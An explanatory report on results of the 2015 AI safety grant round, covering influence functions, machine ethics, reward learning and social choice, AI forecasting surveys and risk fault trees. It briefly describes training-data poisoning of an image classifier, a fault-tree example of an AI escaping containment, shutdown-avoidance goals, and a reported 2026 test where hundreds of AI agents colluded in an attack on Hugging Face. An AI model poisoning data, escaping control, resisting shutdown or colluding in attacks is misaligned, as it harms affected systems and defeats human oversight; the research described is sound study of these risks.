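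Influence scores also helped find wrong labels. Koh and Liang reversed 10 percent of the labels on emails marked as spam or not spam. A simulated reviewer who checked the most influential emails first corrected the labels faster than one who started with the emails the model fit worst or one who chose emails at random.

The same calculation can guide poisoning attacks, which Benjamin Rubinstein's project studied. Koh and Liang used a network that correctly classified 591 test pictures of dogs and fish. They attacked each picture separately, changing training images too slightly for a person to see. Changing one of the 1,800 training images reversed the network's answer on 57 percent of the pictures, and changing ten reversed it on all but one. However, they retrained only the network's last layer, and they expected attacks to become harder with more training data.

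### Why the estimates can fail in deep networks

The formula assumes that the model has one best set of parameters and that training has found it, but neither is generally true of deep networks. In Koh and Liang's test on the small network, retraining started from the existing parameters. A network retrained from scratch may settle on a different solution, and the formula cannot predict which one.

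The approximation can also fail in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose one of 1,000 examples has a gradient of 1. Removing it moves the parameter by an estimated 0.001 if the curvature is 1, but by 1 if the curvature is 0.001, which may be far outside the range where the approximation holds. Researchers usually add a small *damping* number to the curvature to prevent this. Adding 0.01 reduces the estimate from 1 to about 0.09, so the result depends heavily on a number the researcher chose.

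*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) investigated why influence-function estimates often differ from the results of retraining in neural networks. It concluded that the estimates are often a good approximation of how the current network would change if further training reduced the weight of one example while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to their current values. They are therefore still useful for finding mislabelled data, but much less useful for learning what a model would have been like if it had never seen a particular document.

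### Influence functions and language models

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied Koh and Liang's formula to models that classify text. The usual way to explain such a model was to highlight the words that most affected its answer, whereas an influence score points to a training example. In that paper, a positive score means removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

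In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, extended the approach to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the inverse Hessian that needed less computation. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share ideas with the model's answer, not just words. Influence almost disappeared when a training passage gave the key phrases in the opposite order. For example, a sentence that names a person and then describes her may do little to help a model that is given the description and must supply the name.

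A 2024 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues used the same approach to compare factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For reasoning questions, they usually did not, but tended to show how to solve similar problems.

This is one of the clearest cases of later use in the grant round, since these studies would have to change without the formula. The technique comes partly from older statistics, and Koh and Liang made it practical for modern machine learning. The evidence from the largest models is weaker than it looks, because nobody can afford to retrain a model with 52 billion parameters repeatedly to check the estimates.

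### Why a case looks unusual

Thomas Dietterich's group worked on explaining the alarms its anomaly detectors raise. If a bank's program flags a payment that has 40 recorded features, an analyst needs to know which to look at. The group's *sequential feature explanations* reveal one feature at a time, starting with those that do most to make the case look abnormal, until the analyst can decide.

The order matters because a combination of ordinary features can be rare. Suppose one payment in 20 goes abroad and one in 50 exceeds $5,000, but only one in 20,000 does both. An analyst who sees those two features first can investigate at once and ignore the other 38. The group judged an explanation by how few features the analyst had to see, which is a more practical measure than whether it sounds convincing. The features show why the payment is unusual, but not whether it is fraudulent.

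Dietterich and colleagues posted the method online in early 2015, before the grants began. The grant may have supported their further work on explanation, since the institute's page lists a 2016 keynote by the group that covered the subject and a talk by Dietterich and Alan Fern called "Toward Explainable Uncertainty".

### The inside of a model

Much of today's interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations. Researchers look for patterns of activity in a network that correspond to recognisable concepts and trace how one pattern affects another. This can show, for example, whether a language model reached its answer using the steps it wrote down.

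That research grew mainly out of earlier attempts to visualise what the parts of an image classifier respond to, and it has no apparent link to the 2015 projects. Selvaraj's thesis used visualisation techniques that other researchers had already developed. Participants in MIRI's 2016 workshop on transparency discussed the internal states of AI systems, but the Future of Life Institute's page lists no result that later researchers could have built on.

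The demonstrable link between the grant round and current interpretability research is the study of how training data affects a model's outputs. Influence functions might show that stories about robots shaped a model's reply to a question about being shut down, but they would not show how the model produced the reply or whether it has a goal of avoiding shutdown.

Open Philanthropy thought that DARPA's programme on explainable AI might be related to the interest and press coverage around the grants. This is only a guess, and DARPA could easily have started the programme for other reasons. AI researchers had long worked on explanations, as Veloso noted in her proposal, and Koh and Liang cited a 2016 paper on a "right to explanation" in European Union law.

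## Moral judgements in automated decisions

People can understand a decision perfectly well and still disagree about whether it was right. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, received $200,000 to build a system that makes plausible moral judgements. Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova received $275,000 to study how people and machines can reach joint decisions that respect ethical principles. Both projects belong to *machine ethics*, which tries to put moral considerations into a machine's own reasoning. (Another grant, at Oxford, was for a code of ethics for AI researchers themselves.)

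Conitzer's team was concerned with the hard moral choices that people make every day, rather than with preventing an AI catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, he told an interviewer that rogue AI would not be a viable threat for a very long time.

### Extending game theory, or learning from examples

Most AI systems evaluate an action only by its consequences, but people also care about promises, rights and what happened earlier. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues proposed two ways to account for these factors. The paper is listed as an output of the grant and acknowledges the funding.

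One way is to extend game theory. In the *trust game*, Ann has $100 and may give any part of it to the experimenter, who triples it and passes it to Ben. Ben may then return any part of the money. If both care only about money, Ben will return nothing, so Ann will give nothing. Real players generally give money anyway, probably in part because they think it would be wrong for Ben to keep everything after Ann trusted him.

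What Ben owes Ann depends on what she did, so making him generous is not enough. In a method Conitzer and two colleagues published in 2008, a program solves the game, adjusts the players' preferences in light of the solution, and solves it again. Ben now wants Ann to get back at least what she gave. If she gives $50, he receives $150 and returns at least $50, so she loses nothing by trusting him. The method works only for two-player games in which both players can see everything that happens.

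Standard game diagrams also omit some morally relevant facts. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it, in which case it will kill someone else. Many people think diverting it is wrong, but the diagram shows one death either way. Conitzer and colleagues suggested marking one action at each decision as the passive one.

The other way is to learn from examples. Researchers describe each dilemma by a list of features, such as who was at fault, and ask people which action is right. A program then learns to predict their answers. The two approaches can be combined, since the verdict of a moral game theory could be one of the features. The paper reports no experiments, but the team soon tried the second approach on a real problem.

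### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. A kidney exchange lets them swap donors with other patients in the same position, and several countries use algorithms to find the swaps. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a survey to decide which patients such an algorithm should favour when it has to break a tie. The paper acknowledges FLI's grant to Conitzer's project, along with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the National Science Foundation and a Duke University programme. The team ran the experiments between autumn 2016 and summer 2017.

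The team first asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Participants named three categories for consideration much more often than the others: age (80 for, 10 against), behaviour that affects health (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against).

Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis, and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Each attribute had two values, which made eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 choices.

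To turn the choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives the probability that someone chooses patient i over patient j as

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two patients' scores. These are the scores that best fit the answers, with the highest set to 1:

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
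| 30 | 1 a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For example, if the choice is between a 30-year-old who drank heavily and a 70-year-old who rarely drank, and neither has other health problems, the model predicts that people will choose the younger patient with probability 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60 percent.

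The scores never reduce the number of transplants planned on a given day. The program first finds the largest possible number, treating all patients alike. It then chooses the plan of that size with the highest total score. Suppose a patient with type A blood has a type B donor, and two patients with type B blood each have a type A donor. Only one of the type B patients can swap with the type A patient. An ordinary program picks between them arbitrarily, but the adapted one picks the patient with the higher score.

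A score measures how reliably people prefer a patient, not how much more important they think it is to save that patient. The top profile's score is more than four times the next one, but few people would say that one such patient matters as much as four others. This could affect the choice of plan. Suppose one plan saves the patients at the top and bottom of the table, and another saves two patients from the second row. The first plan has the higher total score, 1.003 to 0.472. If the scores fell by 0.001 from each row to the next, the second plan would have the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993.

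Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of a kidney exchange over five years and found that the results depended almost entirely on the order of the profiles and hardly at all on the sizes of the gaps. The ordinary and adapted programs both matched about 62 percent of pairs overall. The ordinary program treated all profiles about equally, while the adapted one matched patients from the top row nearly twice as often as those from the bottom row.

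Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has type O blood and can accept only a type O kidney. For these patients, the survey weights greatly affected their chance of a transplant. The team did not recommend using the weights in a real exchange, where patients, donors and doctors should have a say.

### Preferences and principles in one language

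While Conitzer's team asked people what they thought was right, Rossi's approach was to write down ethical principles and check people's preferences against them. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016), a listed paper that acknowledges the grant, sets out the plan. Some principles would be hard constraints that no decision may violate. Others would be soft constraints, which a system could override if an individually bad action led to enough good overall. Where outcomes are uncertain, the system would keep the risk of a violation below a set limit.

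The plan also addressed group decisions, where combining preferences alone can produce an unethical result. For example, five passengers in a self-driving car might all want it to speed. If the designers count the speed limit as a sixth vote, the passengers outvote it five to one, but if they treat it as a constraint, the car obeys it whatever the passengers want.

To compare preferences with principles, a system needs to represent both in the same form. One possible form is the *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, which ranks many options using a few short statements. In an example from Rossi's *Moral Preferences*, a diner prefers fish to meat, peaches to strawberries, white wine with fish, and red wine with meat. These four statements identify the best of eight possible meals but leave some pairs unranked. Rossi proposed writing a moral ordering in the same way and merging it with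 a person's preferences, which would count only where they were consistent with the moral ordering.

Driving speed provides an example with just two options. Suppose a passenger always prefers to go fast, and a principle calls for driving slowly on country roads:

| Road | Passenger's ranking | Principle's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Country road | Fast, then slow | Slow, then fast |
| Motorway | Fast, then slow | Fast, then slow |

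A simple measure of distance is the share of rankings that conflict, which here is one in two, or 0.5. If the designers allow a distance of at most 0.25, the passenger's preferences are too far from the principle for the system to simply follow them.

In 2016 Rossi described how to measure such distances as an open research question. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia 2018) defines a distance between two CP-nets, gives faster ways to approximate it, and describes a procedure for checking whether preferences are close enough to the principles. In experiments, following the principles did not significantly reduce how well the decisions satisfied people's preferences. The paper directly answers Rossi's question and is best treated as follow-on work.

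A serious wrong can produce a small distance. If the principles cover 20 questions and a passenger disagrees only about speeding past a school, the simple distance is 0.05. Designers could give serious violations more weight, but the formal language cannot determine how serious each one is, so they would have to make that moral judgement themselves.

### Whether a survey can settle a moral question

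One objection to the kidney study is that averaging people's opinions doesn't show what is ethical, since majorities have often been wrong. Conitzer and colleagues replied that combining many people's views may produce better judgements than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This is true only if the mistakes are independent. If 289 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority is almost always wrong.

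Freedman and colleagues accepted that people have biases they would not want a machine to copy. They left race out of the patient descriptions, as most participants would have wanted, but acknowledged that subtler biases could remain. Conitzer's team also argued that a system need not be built to give one true answer. It could follow the values of a particular group, or only those that everyone shares. This makes the designers' choice explicit, but they still have to decide whose values the system should follow.

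Survey answers can also change with the wording or order of the questions. Conitzer and colleagues thought that a system meant to predict people's judgements should reproduce these effects, while one meant to judge coherently should avoid them. The kidney study randomised the order of the pairs and reversed the positions on the screen for half the participants, but questioned each person only once.

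Later work by Boerstler and colleagues, including Conitzer, suggests that this was a real limitation. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), they asked people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time.

Designers can also influence the result through their choice of features. Freedman's team reduced this influence by having participants propose the attributes, but the researchers still made many of the later decisions. They gave age as an example in the question, which probably encouraged people to mention it. They dropped whether a patient has dependents, although 18 people wanted to count it and only five objected. They also chose to represent age by 30 and 70, and unhealthy behaviour by five drinks a day.

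### From kidney patients to language models

A single set of scores can also hide disagreement. If 60 percent of people would always save the younger of two patients and 40 percent the older, a tie-breaking rule based on the scores chooses the younger one every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) instead used the Duke team's survey data to estimate a range of views. Its algorithm draws a set of weights at random from that range, so minority views sometimes determine who gets a kidney.

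Training language models on human feedback raises the same problem. Developers model raters' noisy choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, setting each score p equal to exp(r), where r is the reward. Fitting one reward function to many raters' comparisons therefore resolves their disagreements, even if the designers never consider how.

Voting theory, also called *social choice theory*, helps show what it does. Suppose 100 people rank three answers, A, B and C:

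| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But B scores 140 points to A's 120 under the *Borda count*, which gives an answer one point each time someone ranks it above another. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that standard reward learning implicitly follows the Borda count when raters differ in ways that are not recorded in the model's data. Standard reward learning would therefore give B the highest reward.

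The kidney survey did much the same. Every participant judged every pair, so the Bradley–Terry scores must rank the profiles by how often people chose them, which is a Borda count. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it is odd for a developer to use a voting rule without having chosen it.

During the grant, Conitzer raised the problem of combining conflicting moral judgements in a conference talk, *Moral Artificial Intelligence and the Societal Tradeoffs Problem* (2017). In 2024 he, Freedman, Stuart Russell and others applied it to language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. This follow-on work is the clearest path from either project into alignment research. Freedman had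 moved to Berkeley, Russell's university, by the time the kidney study appeared.

Research on the subject has since grown. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compared training methods by how much average satisfaction they could lose when people's preferences differ. Their analysis favoured a method designed to find answers that would not lose to any alternative in a vote. Developers do not appear to have replaced ordinary reward learning with an explicit voting rule.

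Rossi's formal methods remained mostly within machine ethics. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) connected ethical limits on preferences with value alignment. Researchers including Rossi later extended CP-nets to model when people think jumping a queue is acceptable. But alignment researchers seldom use CP-nets or the moral game theory that Conitzer proposed.

One likely reason is that language models made the formal descriptions less necessary. In 2017 Conitzer and colleagues had to represent dilemmas as lists of features because programs could not understand them in ordinary language. Greene and colleagues had warned that to follow even a rule such as "don't lie", a machine must recognise a lie, which seemed to require something like general intelligence. Current models can often do this from a plain description, so developers now write principles in ordinary English and train models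 to follow them. This approach is more flexible, but it doesn't allow the exact comparison between a preference and a principle that Rossi wanted.

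## Forecasts, labour economics and trading agents

Seven of the 2015 projects studied when capable AI might arrive and what sort of economy it would enter, both of which affect how much any safety method matters. Katja Grace's AI Impacts ($49,310), Seth Baum ($100,000) and Owen Cotton-Barratt ($119,670) worked on forecasts and risk. Michael Webb ($76,318) and Moshe Vardi ($69,000) studied the future of work, and David Parkes and Michael Wellman ($200,000 each) studied large numbers of interacting machines. The best-known result by far is a survey of AI researchers connected to the AI Impacts grant, the smallest of the seven.

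### Brains, computers and sudden jumps

Grace's group, AI Impacts, planned to investigate factual questions that forecasts of AI depend on and publish the answers as online articles. One question was when computers would be powerful enough to run something as complex as a brain. The group measured communication instead of calculation, using a supercomputer benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts how many links in a large network a machine can follow each second.

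In a brain, the links are synapses, and each signal that crosses one counts as a traversal. The group assumed 180 to 320 trillion synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, that range spans nearly eight years of progress. Even with a precise figure, one could estimate only when the hardware would be sufficient, because someone would still have to write the software. The proposal on the Future of Life Institute page describes this estimate as already made, so the grant did not pay for the original version.

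The other question was whether AI might improve very suddenly. AI Impacts collected cases of abrupt progress in other technologies and measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If the range of a weapon had grown by 1 kilometre a year and a new design added 100 kilometres, that would be a 100-year jump. In a 2020 summary, well after the grant, Grace reported ten clear jumps of more than 100 years, including the first nuclear weapons. Her group mostly studied technologies that seemed likely to contain a jump, so the results show that such jumps happen but not how often.

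### Asking researchers for dates

In 2016 Grace and four colleagues, including Owain Evans, surveyed people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports 352 responses, about 21 percent of those invited.

The central question was about *high-level machine intelligence*, which the team defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the probability of reaching this point within a given number of years, while others gave the number of years until that probability reached a given level. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) combined the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and reported a 50 percent chance within 45 years.

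Other respondents answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation, and their combined answer was 120 years. This makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition. AI Impacts ran the latest edition in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures from that edition.

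| Survey carried out | Responses analysed | Year with a 50% chance, every task | Year with a 50% chance, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than the passage of time has. The date for every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, but in the latest edition the dates are 2042 for tasks and 2098 for jobs, a gap of 56 years. Quoting only the first date leaves out half of the result. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions may explain part of it. Thinking about particular jobs may also bring to mind obstacles that "every task" does not.

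A separate survey from late 2019 put the 50 percent point at 2060, similar to the 2016 survey's result for tasks (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both surveys, so the second was not a fully independent check on the first.

### The chance of extinction

The survey's most quoted figure is the probability respondents give that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, points out that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

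In the December 2024 edition, the median doubled to 10 percent, but the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5 and 10. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent. If about 2 percent of them had answered 5 percent instead, the median would have been below 10 percent again.

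Framing affects answers to this question too. In 2023, one version covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question, even though the general question includes those catastrophes. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is across the group rather than within any one person's answers.

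Critics have also suspected that worried researchers are more likely to respond. Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10 percent replied in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods answers this objection at length. The invitation describes the subject as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the final page, which means that few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. The best evidence against the objection is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent.

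This is good evidence that people already very worried about AI did not produce the headline figure, but it does not rule out other differences between the people who answered and the 85 percent who did not. AI Impacts found two such differences. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia also took part less often and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so correcting for their lower participation would raise the estimate. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

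Portfolio also describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because a person can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else. In the December 2024 survey, 83 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. When asked about the speed of progress over the next five years, 34 percent preferred faster and 34 percent preferred slower.

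### Influence and accuracy

According to AI Impacts, the 2017 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world that year, and TIME (2024) included Grace in its list of influential people in AI. News coverage still cites the figures. In autumn 2026, the Czech site SMARTmania cited the latest edition of the survey in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* as context for warnings from a dozen current and former employees of AI companies.

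Other researchers have reused the survey's questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, which shows how much a self-selected group can differ from a broad sample. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk suspects that the models were partly repeating published surveys, in which case their answers are not an independent check on the survey.

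How much the grant contributed is less clear. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would support the project until September 2015, and that FLI's money would support it for another year. Together the two grants were enough for one part-time researcher. The first survey took place in 2016, so FLI's money probably paid for some of the work, though no papers appear under Grace's project in FLI's publication lists. The later editions are follow-on work on a much larger scale. Paying respondents for a single edition can cost around $100,000, about twice the whole grant.

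The survey's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2016, respondents expected machines to translate languages as well as people do by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Language models could write a good high-school essay by 2023, about three years earlier than predicted. Other predictions, such as machines writing a bestselling book by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053, are too distant to judge.

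The date for every task has also moved earlier in every new edition. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in a row would all be earlier one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that researchers keep underestimating progress. The largest revision, 12 years, came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI Impacts expanded its sample from two publication venues to six. Forecasts that move so far in response to one year's news are not very informative about the 2040s, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating them as rough estimates. The survey is much better evidence of what researchers believe, and it refuted the common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it.

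### Fault trees for superintelligence

Baum planned to calculate the probability of catastrophe, rather than make a single guess, by using *fault trees*, which engineers developed for systems such as missiles and nuclear reactors. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. The events below an AND gate must all happen to cause the event above it, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent, while any one event below an OR gate is enough.

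For example, suppose a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe only if three things are true:

- Someone builds it (probability 0.5).
- It has harmful goals (0.4).
- Containment fails. This happens if the system escapes (0.3) or a person releases it (0.2), so the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

The probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.44, or 8.8 percent. The tree also shows which precautions would reduce this risk most. Halving the chance that a person releases the system lowers the total to 7.4 percent, while halving the chance of harmful goals lowers it to 4.4 percent. Baum planned to add *influence diagrams*, which connect decisions, such as a government safety requirement, to the probabilities they would change.

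Multiplying the probabilities is wrong if the events share a cause. Suppose half of all projects are rushed. A rushed project has a 70 percent chance of producing harmful goals and an 80 percent chance of failed containment, compared with 10 and 8 percent for a careful one. The averages are still 40 and 44 percent, but the probability of catastrophe is now 14.2 percent instead of 8.8. This is a serious problem for AI because the competitive pressure that leads a company to neglect one safeguard would probably lead it to neglect others.

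Anthony Barrett and Baum published a model of this kind in 2017. They took the tree's structure from existing writing about superintelligence and presented it as a foundation for later numerical estimates. Starting with the structure was sensible, but the tree organises other people's arguments and adds no new evidence about how likely each event is. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but no such records exist for superintelligent machines.

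The Future of Life Institute page also lists two papers by Roman Yampolskiy, who presented research with Baum and Barrett at a 2015 meeting of risk analysts. One classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous, according to whether the cause arises before or after people start using the system and whether the cause is deliberate, accidental, environmental or internal. The other, written with Federico Pistono, considers how someone might create a malevolent system on purpose.

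### When safety work pays most

Cotton-Barratt asked how to divide effort between AI that might arrive soon and AI that might arrive much later. His proposal, also on the Future of Life Institute page, described a model of how much good an extra unit of safety work would do in each case. The model assumed diminishing returns, so the work is worth less if many other people will also do it.

One simple version assumes that every doubling of the total work does the same amount of good. The value of extra work aimed at a scenario is then proportional to

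p × r / W

where p is the probability of the scenario, r is the number of researcher-years the work adds by then, and W is the total that others will have done.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in 10 years, when others will have done 100 researcher-years of safety work, and an 80 percent chance that it arrives in 40 years, when they will have done 4,000. One researcher-year is worth 0.2 × 1 / 100 = 0.002 if aimed at the early scenario and 0.8 × 1 / 4,000 = 0.0002 if aimed at the late one. The early scenario deserves priority even though it is a quarter as likely, because others have little time to contribute before it.

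Building up the field can reverse this result. If a year spent teaching students now leads to 20 additional researcher-years before the late date, it is worth 0.8 × 20 / 4,000 = 0.004, twice as much as direct work on the early scenario. The proposal likewise concluded that direct work is generally better if AI will arrive soon, and that theory and training are generally better if it will not.

Under the proposal, the numbers would come from existing forecasts of when AI will arrive, expert judgements, and a study of past attempts to prepare for future problems. The study was meant to measure "near-sightedness", the tendency to make better progress on near-term problems. If distant problems are hard to understand in advance, direct work on them now is worth even less than the formula implies.

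By mid-2016 Cotton-Barratt had developed informal versions of the model and thought it should separately cover the case where one organisation uses AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. FLI's publication lists include nothing from the project. He had already argued for prioritising risks that might come early in a 2015 technical report, so the main idea predates the grant. The planned numerical estimates would have been the new contribution.

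### Taxes in an automated economy

In his project, Webb assumed that machines would eventually do most work. In his summary on the Future of Life Institute page, he described a conflict between supporting people without jobs and encouraging the effort that leads to further progress.

For example, suppose that in a town of 100 people, every worker earns $50,000 and everyone without work receives $20,000. If 20 people have no work, each of the 80 workers must pay $5,000 in tax, or 10 percent. If 60 people have no work, each of the 40 workers must pay $30,000, or 60 percent, and many may decide to work less. Automation could also offset this by raising the remaining workers' earnings. If they each earn $150,000, the same payments require a tax of only 20 percent.

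Webb wanted to find the best path for taxes and subsidies over time, because high taxes now may leave less to share later. Suppose a 40 percent tax allows the economy to grow by 2 percent a year and a 30 percent tax allows 3 percent. The higher tax raises a third more money at first, but after about 30 years the lower tax raises more. To choose between these paths, economists must decide how to compare people who are poor now with people who will be alive in 30 years. They must also know how strongly taxes affect growth, which is disputed. If most income goes to the owners of machines, a government could tax those owners instead of the remaining workers.

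FLI's lists include no paper by Webb on this problem. His well-known research from the following years addresses related questions. With Nicholas Bloom and two other economists, he found that new ideas are getting harder to find, in that it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. He also compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions and concluded that AI would affect highly skilled work more than earlier waves of automation had. Both results are relevant to the tax problem because they concern how much effort progress requires and who might lose work, but neither solves it.

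Vardi's grant was for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work in Washington, planned for spring 2017. He wanted policymakers to hear from technologists, economists and other scholars instead of relying on what he regarded as alarmist media coverage. The Future of Life Institute page describes only the plan, and its record of results ends before spring 2017.

### Rules for machines with different owners

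Parkes expected that companies, governments and individuals with different goals would own a very large number of AI systems. He proposed to govern these systems with *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants produce a good overall result.

The standard example is an auction. Suppose two delivery robots want the same loading bay, which is worth $10 to the first robot's owner and $7 to the second's. If the winner pays its own bid, the first robot should try to guess the other's bid and offer slightly more. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the first robot can bid its true value of $10 without predicting the other's bid. If the second robot bids $7, the first wins and pays $7. A lower bid would not reduce that price and might lose the bay. A bid above $10 would change the result only if the other robot also bid more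 than $10, and the first robot would then pay more than the bay is worth to its owner.

That argument applies to a single auction. Two robots that learn from thousands of auctions might discover that they do better by taking turns to bid nothing, each letting the other get the bay free. Parkes therefore planned to study mechanisms for agents that learn by trial and error.

He also planned to study privacy, which was the subject of the project's main listed result, a 2016 paper by Aristide Tossou and Christos Dimitrakakis. It concerns *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses between options whose value it has to learn. A clinic comparing two treatments is an example. One common method chooses the option with the highest value of

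average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of patients so far and n is the number who received that treatment. Suppose treatment A has worked for 60 percent of 90 patients and B for 50 percent of 10. The totals are 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 for A and 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46 for B, so the program tries B again because it knows less about it.

These choices can reveal private information. Someone who knows every result except the last patient's may be able to infer that result from the program's next choice of treatment. *Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise. Apart from a small allowance for failure, changing one patient's result can change the probability of any sequence of choices by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε = 0.1, the maximum change is about 11 percent.

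Noise also leads to worse choices. With earlier private methods, the loss over T patients, compared with always choosing the better treatment, grew in proportion to (log T)²/ε². Tossou and Dimitrakakis reduced this to log T + 1/ε, mainly by updating the noisy averages at intervals instead of after every patient. With a million patients and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the theoretical loss falls from about 19,000 to about 24. Their method protects the people whose data the program uses but does not stop a participant from lying about its results, so it covers only one part of Parkes's plan.

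A 2017 paper by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues studied what they called the helper-AI problem, in which a person and a machine want the same thing but the person is wrong about how the world works. For example, a driver may avoid a short mountain road because she wrongly believes her car cannot handle it. If the car commits in advance to taking over on the difficult stretch, she may be willing to use the road. The machine has to work around the person's mistaken beliefs, but it already knows her goal, which it would have to learn in Russell's cooperative game. The subject fits the project closely, but that alone does not show that the grant funded the paper.

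In follow-on work, Parkes helped develop the AI Economist, a 2020 system that connects his project's theme with Webb's. Simulated workers learn how to earn money while a second learning program adjusts their taxes, and the workers and the program adapt to each other. In these small artificial economies, the program's taxes balanced equality and productivity better than standard tax formulas did, but the results are not a sound basis for setting real taxes.

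Interacting agents are now a practical concern. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Mechanism design would have helped little, because it is intended for participants with competing interests, while these agents all belonged to one company and their cooperation was the problem. It is better suited to markets in which agents trade for different owners.

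### False orders in simulated markets

Such markets already exist in finance, where programs do much of the trading faster than any person can follow. Wellman proposed to simulate these markets to look for weaknesses, since nobody can experiment on a real stock exchange.

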